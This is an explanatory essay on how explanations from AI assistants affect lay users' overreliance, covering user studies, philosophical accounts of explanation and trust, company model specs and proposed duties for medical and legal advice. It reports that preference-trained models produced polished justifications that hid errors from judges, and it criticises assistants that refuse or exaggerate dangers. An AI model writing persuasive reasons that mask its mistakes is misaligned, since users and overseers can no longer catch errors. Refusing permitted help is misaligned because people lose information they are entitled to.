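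When the biographies were easy, highlighting reduced overreliance on the AI. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights agreed with the AI's wrong answers slightly more often than people without them. This change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI, but not for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues warn against generalising from one task and one kind of explanation.

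The two experiments' results are compatible because the tasks were hard for different reasons. A large maze takes a lot of effort to solve, but anyone can see whether a finished route crosses a wall. A hard biography could plausibly describe more than one profession, and a highlighted word such as "hospital" would not show which is right. For a lay user, most medical and legal questions are more like the hard biographies.

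Newer experiments with LLMs have mostly had similar results. In Irons and colleagues' study, people given the three paragraphs instead of the full article took about 13 seconds less per answer and were just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. People given the explanation saved nearly eight seconds more but missed many errors. The groups differed most on answers that combined several facts, and much less on simple ones such as a location.

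*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which explanations did not increase overreliance. People often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. An explanation may do less harm when readers can easily compare it with the evidence.

Being willing to check is not always enough. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' study said they had carefully verified the medical answers by web search and felt very confident, but they got only half of them right.

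### When the AI is nearly always right

Persuasion looks worse in these experiments than it might in everyday use, because the researchers often made the AI wrong half the time. Palod and colleagues, who did this deliberately, point out that people who trusted every answer from a nearly perfect AI would be right most of the time.

Fok and Weld give an extreme example in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI, and that choice is sensible even if the AI turns out to be wrong. Likewise, a patient who goes to the best doctor in the world has not chosen badly just because the treatment fails. Fok and Weld would therefore judge reliance by who was more likely to be right beforehand. By that standard, an explanation that persuades people to accept such an AI's answers helps them, even if they learn nothing from it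 about which answers to doubt.

The quiz results show how much this matters. Kim and colleagues made half the AI's answers wrong, but their acceptance rates can also be used to estimate what would happen if 90% were right. With explanations, people accepted 78.2% of the right answers and rejected 17.2% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy would be:

0.9 × 78.2% + 0.1 × 17.2% = 72.1%

| What came with the answer | Accuracy if the AI is right half the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
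|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation only | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources only | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 51.5% | 74.2% |
| Copying every answer | 50.0% | 90.0% |

Explanations start to do better than links when the AI is right about 75% of the time. When it is right 90% of the time, the two together do best.

The estimate assumes that acceptance rates stay the same as the AI becomes more accurate. That might not hold for people who had used the AI for months and seen it do well. The quiz questions also made persuasion easier, because Kim and colleagues chose ones that most people got wrong. People rejected a third of the right answers that came without support, so explanations could help in many cases.

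Even with both aids, people would do much worse than someone who copied every one of the AI's answers. If an AI is right 90% of the time and all mistakes are equally bad, the most useful thing to tell people is its track record.

But some mistakes do more harm than others. Per 1,000 answers from the 90%-accurate AI, replacing links with explanations would lead people to accept about 43 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. Links are still better if accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it easily could for the woman with the skipped heartbeats.

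An AI with high average accuracy can also do badly on some kinds of questions. If one question in ten is unusual, an AI that is right on 95% of ordinary questions and 45% of unusual ones is right 90% of the time overall. At the quiz's acceptance rates, people would get about 51% of the unusual questions right with links and 45% with explanations. Accuracy also varies between users because some leave out facts that the AI needs, as in Bean and colleagues' trial.

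A more accurate AI's mistakes may also be harder to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. Three other AI models read the answers and their justifications and judged whether the answers were right. The most accurate models' justifications tended to be among the least helpful to the judges, mainly because the judges missed more of the wrong answers.

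Zhu and colleagues saw a similar change during one small model's training. They looked at wrong answers that the judges had missed when they saw no justification. Before the model was trained to write the kind of reply people prefer, reading its justifications helped the judges catch 72% of these errors. After that training, the figure was 60%. More polished writing may have removed clues that something was wrong.

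This evidence comes mostly from AI judges. In the one test with people, 19 students judged 83.6% of mathematics answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, but both the difference and the sample were small. Rewording the justifications or adding calibrated statements of confidence did not reliably help the AI judges. They did better when the justification included new information, either from the model's other attempts at a mathematics problem or from outside fact-checking.

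Someone who accepts every answer without checking also can't notice when the AI gets worse. Suppose an update cuts an assistant's accuracy on tenancy questions from 95% to 75%. A user who checked 20 answers against a reliable source would expect to find one mistake before the update and five after it. Fok and Weld's case for deferring depends on the AI still being more likely than the user to be right, so somebody has to keep testing whether it is.

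### What laboratory studies leave out

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. Zhang and colleagues paid a bonus of one penny per correct answer, and Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents. Since a larger bonus reduced overreliance in the maze studies, people might check more carefully when their health or home is at risk. But high stakes don't guarantee careful checking. The man in the Arizona will dispute risked losing a court case and still did nothing to verify his citations.

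Most of the experiments also used fixed replies. Kim and colleagues let people write a follow-up question, but nobody got an answer. In real conversations, a follow-up can expose a contradiction or bring out a symptom the user forgot to mention, but it can also give the assistant another chance to defend a mistake.

Sessions were short, typically 15 to 25 minutes. Someone who uses an assistant every day might gradually learn which kinds of question it gets wrong, at least when they later find out the right answer. They might also stop checking, as some people seemed to do within a single session of Li and Aral's experiment.

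The studies also used old models, GPT-4o for the quiz answers and DeepSeek R1 for the exam experiment. Current models make fewer mistakes, so people would be right to accept more of their answers, but we can't tell from these results how well people would catch the mistakes that remain. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 50 mistakes, compared with 500 in an experiment where half the answers are wrong. Researchers who kept the real error rate would therefore need ten times as many answers to study the same number of mistakes.

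## What an AI assistant owes a user who cannot check it

The law does not cover most conversations with a general-purpose assistant, so what the assistant should do for a lay user is partly an ethical question. Philosophers have long argued about what doctors, officials and other experts owe people who cannot check their work. Nobody can discipline or sue an assistant itself, so its duties belong to the company that builds it.

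### Reasons people can act on

Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions they cannot avoid, such as welfare offices and courts. She bases the right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence an institution's rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. A right exists only if it protects an important interest better than the alternatives would, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject.

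The explanation she describes gives the rule, the main reasons for it, and what people generally have to do to get the result they want. It need not describe how the institution reached a particular decision. Her example is an Australian system that looked for welfare fraud by averaging each person's income over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The system would count $1,000 for every fortnight and flag the picker as having claimed too much. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge false debts without knowing how the system had produced their own notice.

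An explanation simple enough for most people may be too crude to use, while an accurate one may be too complex. Tailoring explanations to each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh replies that institutions should explain their general rules and give people free experts to help apply them. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices that read only "failure to cooperate", whereas a caseworker could once have told them which signature was missing.

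Other philosophers doubt that there is such a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and would judge the systems by their outcomes. Cordasco and Véliz argue that demanding full explanations makes decisions worse when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. They think people are sometimes owed full explanations anyway, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that explanations meant to empower people can leave them dependent on whoever supplies them. People given free experts could become dependent in the same way.

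The right Vredenburgh defends does not apply directly to an assistant, because nobody has to consult one and it cannot stop anyone's benefits. But someone who asks an assistant about a refused claim is using it as the free expert, a role Vredenburgh accepts AI could fill in some cases. The assistant should give them what a good caseworker would, including the rule that applied, the missing document and how to appeal.

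### Results before reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, whether a recommendation works matters more than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. London therefore calls a general preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice".

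One objection is that a system can score well and still have a dangerous flaw that nobody notices without looking inside. For example, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rating was accurate, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home might have sent away the people who most needed treatment.

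London replies that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the danger comes from using it to answer a different question. He would limit each system to the tasks researchers have tested it on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials that compare AI with current practice and measure what happens to patients.

By that standard, general-purpose assistants have earned trust for few of the tasks people use them for. They answer almost anything, and no company could run a trial for every kind of question. In Bean and colleagues' trial, models that scored well on exam questions did not help the public choose better care. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the wider debate, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but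 not against all unexplained medical AI. Following an assistant's advice at home, without a doctor, is closer to the autonomous case.

### Reasons shaped by their audience

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen argues that making experts justify themselves to the public can make them worse at their jobs. Many of an expert's real reasons are unavailable to other people. An experienced paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is seriously ill without being able to turn that impression into an argument. If experts must always give reasons that outsiders can follow, they will look for reasons of that kind.

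Nguyen describes three possible effects. Suppose the government judges a public arts funder by ticket sales. The funder might choose a play for its artistic merit and invent a commercial justification (deception). It might consider only plays that will sell reasonably well, then pick the best of them (limitation). Or it might choose whatever will sell the most tickets (guidance), in which case its artistic expertise no longer matters.

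Nguyen argues that judging experts only on results, as London and Taylor suggest, still requires someone to choose the measure, and that choosing well often takes expertise. For example, the US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be failing. Nguyen still thinks transparency is often worth its drawbacks, because it exposes corruption and bias. He also accepts that patients know their own values better than their doctors do.

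AI companies may create a similar pressure when they train assistants on people's ratings, because a rater who cannot judge the medical content of an answer can still judge how good its reasons sound. Zhu and colleagues found that such training made one small model's justifications less useful for catching errors. This is thin evidence, but it fits what Nguyen would expect. The texts in the mole study justified another system's verdict, so they resemble what Nguyen calls deception, although nobody meant to mislead.

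### Trust that follows the evidence

Nguyen developed his argument from a point by the philosopher Onora O'Neill. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), O'Neill argues that publishing more information does not by itself make people better at deciding whom to trust. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says the aim should be more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, rather than more trust overall. This is close to what the experiments measure as discrimination.

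O'Neill thinks people can place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and check something about that source. It is not enough to find the same claim in several newspapers, which may have copied each other, or to cite a favourite website. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she says that non-experts need usable evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. Her example of failure is the medical consent form, a long document that patients sign but cannot understand. It protects the hospital without helping patients decide whether to trust it.

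O'Neill would have people with enough time and experience examine professionals' work and report on it. She accepts that there is no complete answer to who checks the examiners, because at some point people have to trust someone. She uses school league tables to illustrate a second problem, which is that detailed reports are hard for the public to use, while simple rankings can mislead. She thinks better systems are possible but does not design one, because the details would vary from field to field.

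Outside testers could publish an assistant's error rates for particular kinds of questions. Someone asking about two medicines could then see how often the assistant had missed a dangerous combination. They could understand that figure without knowing any pharmacology, and would need to trust only the testers. The company behind the assistant would also have to answer for serious mistakes, which publishing error rates alone doesn't ensure.

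O'Neill's account fits lay users best because it starts from what they can assess. Her examiners would do much the same job as London's trials, and Vredenburgh's free experts could help people use the results. Nguyen's warning applies to all of these proposals, since a company that competes on a published score has a reason to train for the score.

### What the companies ask of their assistants

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a public framework, but it doesn't show how the models behave in practice. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) lists preventing serious harm and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. These goals can conflict. For example, a disclaimer on every medical answer might protect the company without helping anyone spot a mistake.

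Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an earlier edition of the spec. Models should express uncertainty, state their assumptions, ask clarifying questions when appropriate, and provide information "without giving regulated advice". They should not lie to the user or flatter them. The first edition, from 2024, ranked possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The ranking is sensible, but a model can follow it only if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

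OpenAI's usage policies forbid using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. After an update in October 2025, rumours spread that ChatGPT would no longer discuss these subjects. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that OpenAI denied this. Karan Singhal, its head of medical AI, said that ChatGPT was never meant to replace experts but could still help people understand complex medical and legal topics.

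Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is the company's equivalent document for Claude. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to express no more or less confidence than it has, and to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude's visible reasoning should also reflect the reasoning that drives its answer. The constitution's tone on professional advice differs from that of OpenAI's rule. Anthropic wants Claude to give frank advice suited to the person's situation, and counts needless caveats as a failing.

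Both companies want honest answers, which rules out invented sources as well as false claims. But in the test described by Hua and colleagues, models from both companies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A published rule is useful mainly because outsiders can test the models against it.

### What legal experts wanted

Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, asked 20 legal experts how a chatbot should answer the public's legal questions. Most were practising lawyers or law academics in the United States. In workshops in August 2023, the experts discussed realistic questions about matters such as housing, jobs and criminal charges, many adapted from Reddit. For each one, they could choose from seven kinds of response or write their own.

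None of the experts chose a bare content warning, and few chose a reply that recommended a course of action. Most preferred replies that gave relevant information or helped the person work through the question. Experts who used AI more often were more open to detailed, tailored answers.

Many of the experts distinguished legal information from legal opinion. A chatbot could tell someone that drunk driving is illegal in Washington state, but it should not tell them whether falling asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car after drinking counts as drunk driving. It also should not predict whether they would win a case, or weigh an action's risks against its benefits.

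This distinction would protect people from some bad advice, but it would leave them to apply the law to their own case, which is the hardest part. The experts themselves found the line hard to draw, and Cheong and colleagues mention a 1960s case in which a court held that even a booklet about trusts and taxes had crossed it.

The experts' most promising suggestion was that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as lawyers do at a first meeting. Lawyers spend much of that time finding out facts the client didn't know were important. Even this worried some of the experts, one of whom said, "You're starting to make the AI become your lawyer." Others pointed out that conversations with a chatbot lack the legal protection of those with a lawyer, so an opponent might obtain them through a court order. An assistant that asks someone about a possible crime should therefore warn them of this before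 they answer.

Several experts also worried that nobody is held accountable for a chatbot's mistakes. A lawyer can be liable even for informal advice, whereas AI companies can rely on disclaimers that users cannot negotiate. The experts were a small group recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, and lawyers have an interest in limiting competition from AI. The experts judged which answers seemed appropriate, but nobody tested whether those answers would lead to better decisions.

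### Six possible duties

An assistant should ask the user for missing facts. This duty has the best evidence, since Google's symptom chatbots were more accurate when they interviewed people first. The main drawback is that answering questions can make people accept more of the assistant's mistakes, as Zheng and colleagues found. An assistant can limit this by asking only questions whose answers could change its advice, and by telling the user how each answer could change it.

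An assistant should sound less confident on the kinds of question it often gets wrong than on those it nearly always gets right. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence helped readers in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, but the confidence that assistants state is often a poor guide to whether they are right. Developers therefore first have to measure how often an assistant is right on each kind of question. If nobody has measured this, the assistant should say so and not invent a percentage.

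When an AI is usually right, giving the strongest case against its answer probably lowers people's average accuracy. The assistant should therefore include that case mainly when accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one. Often the best opposing case is a single fact that would change the advice. For the woman with the skipped heartbeats, one such fact would be that she had fainted recently.

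*An assistant should offer a check the user can make.* Links mainly help the minority of users who open them. An assistant could make checking easier by quoting the relevant sentence or naming the section of a leaflet to read. The check also has to test the right thing. Looking up section 106 would not have done that for the homeowner with the metal fence.

*An assistant should not present reasons written after an answer as the reasons that led to it.* In the exam experiment, people often mistook such reasons for an account of how the AI had reached its answer. An assistant could introduce them as "evidence for this answer" and avoid phrases such as "I concluded this because". This takes almost no effort. None of the experiments tested whether it would reduce overreliance, so the main argument for it is honesty, especially as the assistant may be unable to report how it reached its answer.

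*Refer serious or irreversible choices to an accountable person.* Someone about to stop a medicine or sign away a legal claim may have no chance to correct a mistake later. A professional can examine the facts and has to answer for careless advice. Referring someone is worthwhile when:

chance the AI is wrong × share of its mistakes the professional would catch × harm from a mistake > cost of seeing the professional

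Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a pharmacist would catch 80% of its mistakes, and a mistake would do as much harm as losing 100 hours. Referring the user to the pharmacist then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 hours, which is well worth a half-hour trip. At the same rates, seeing a lawyer for a fee equal to 40 hours' wages would be worth it only if a mistake did at least ten times as much harm, as losing a home easily could.

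### A painkiller and blood-pressure tablets

Suppose a man of 70 with a sore back asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets. A fluent assistant might reply:

"Yes, you can usually take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. They work in different ways. Your tablets lower the pressure in your blood vessels, while ibuprofen stops your body making chemicals that cause pain and swelling. It's best to take the lowest dose that helps, with food, for no more than a few days."

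The description of how the drugs work is roughly right, and the dose advice is sensible. But two drugs that work in different ways can still be dangerous together. Some of the chemicals that ibuprofen suppresses also help keep blood flowing through the kidneys. The man is unlikely to know this, so nothing in the answer would make him suspicious.

The standard US label for over-the-counter ibuprofen tells people to ask a doctor before using it if they have high blood pressure or take a diuretic, a drug that increases urination. The FDA-approved label for lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, warns that ibuprofen and similar painkillers can weaken its effect. It also warns that the combination can damage the kidneys, sometimes severely, in people who are elderly, are dehydrated, take a diuretic or already have poor kidney function. Ibuprofen interferes less with some other blood-pressure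 drugs, such as amlodipine.

An assistant that followed the six duties might reply:

"It's safest not to take ibuprofen until a pharmacist or doctor has checked it against your tablets. What are they called, and is one of them a diuretic (water tablet)? Do you have kidney or heart disease, or have you been vomiting or not drinking much? Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the tablets that lower it, and some combinations can damage the kidneys. Many people take it for a few days without trouble, and with some tablets your pharmacist may say it's fine. Paracetamol is usually a better choice if you have no liver disease and take nothing else that contains it, but the fizzy kind is best avoided because it contains a lot of sodium. You can check this yourself in the leaflet that came with your tablets, under 'ibuprofen' or 'NSAIDs', the group it belongs to."

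This reply gives the man something safe to do even if he never answers the questions. If he does answer, the advice should change. If he says he takes lisinopril and a water tablet, the assistant should tell him firmly not to take ibuprofen unless his doctor agrees. If he takes only amlodipine and has healthy kidneys, the assistant can sound less worried while still suggesting that he ask the pharmacist.

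He can check the advice at home against the leaflet, which should be in the box. The last sentence tells him which word to look for. Without it, he might read a warning about NSAIDs and not realise that it applied to ibuprofen. The assistant doesn't claim to describe how it reached its advice, and it includes the main counterpoint, that many people take ibuprofen without trouble.

No experiment has compared these two replies. The second contains safer advice, but researchers would have to test whether people understand it and act on it.

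### What the duties cost

The careful reply is nearly three times as long as the fluent one. People may skip parts of it, and those who read it all may trust it too much because of its length. An assistant should therefore put the advice and the questions first, and leave out anything that would not affect what the person does. For example, one line is enough to answer whether ibuprofen comes in 200-milligram tablets.

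Warnings lose their effect if they come with every answer, so the assistant has to give some answers without one, and a few of those will be wrong. When it does warn, a specific warning, such as one about water tablets, gives the reader something to act on.

Caution can turn into paternalism, as it did when Nadine Montgomery's doctor did not tell her about a risk. An assistant that refuses to discuss ibuprofen, or exaggerates its dangers to frighten the man away from it, would also make his decision for him. He may have tried paracetamol already and may accept some risk to sleep. On Nguyen's account, he is the expert on how much that matters to him. The assistant should tell him the risk and recommend a check, but it should not hide what it knows to make him get one.

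Referral is hardest on people who cannot get professional help. Telling a tenant to consult a lawyer is no use if the tenant cannot afford one. Some of the experts in Cheong and colleagues' study said that advice should take account of a person's money, time and location. If an assistant withholds an answer from such a tenant, the tenant may end up guessing or missing a deadline.

For that tenant, the assistant should look for the cheapest competent help, such as a legal aid line or a court's free guides. It should also give its best answer, say which facts would change it, and first suggest steps that keep other options open. For example, replying to the court before the deadline usually does less harm than moving out based on a chatbot's assessment that the case is hopeless. The tenant would still be relying on unchecked advice for which nobody may be accountable.
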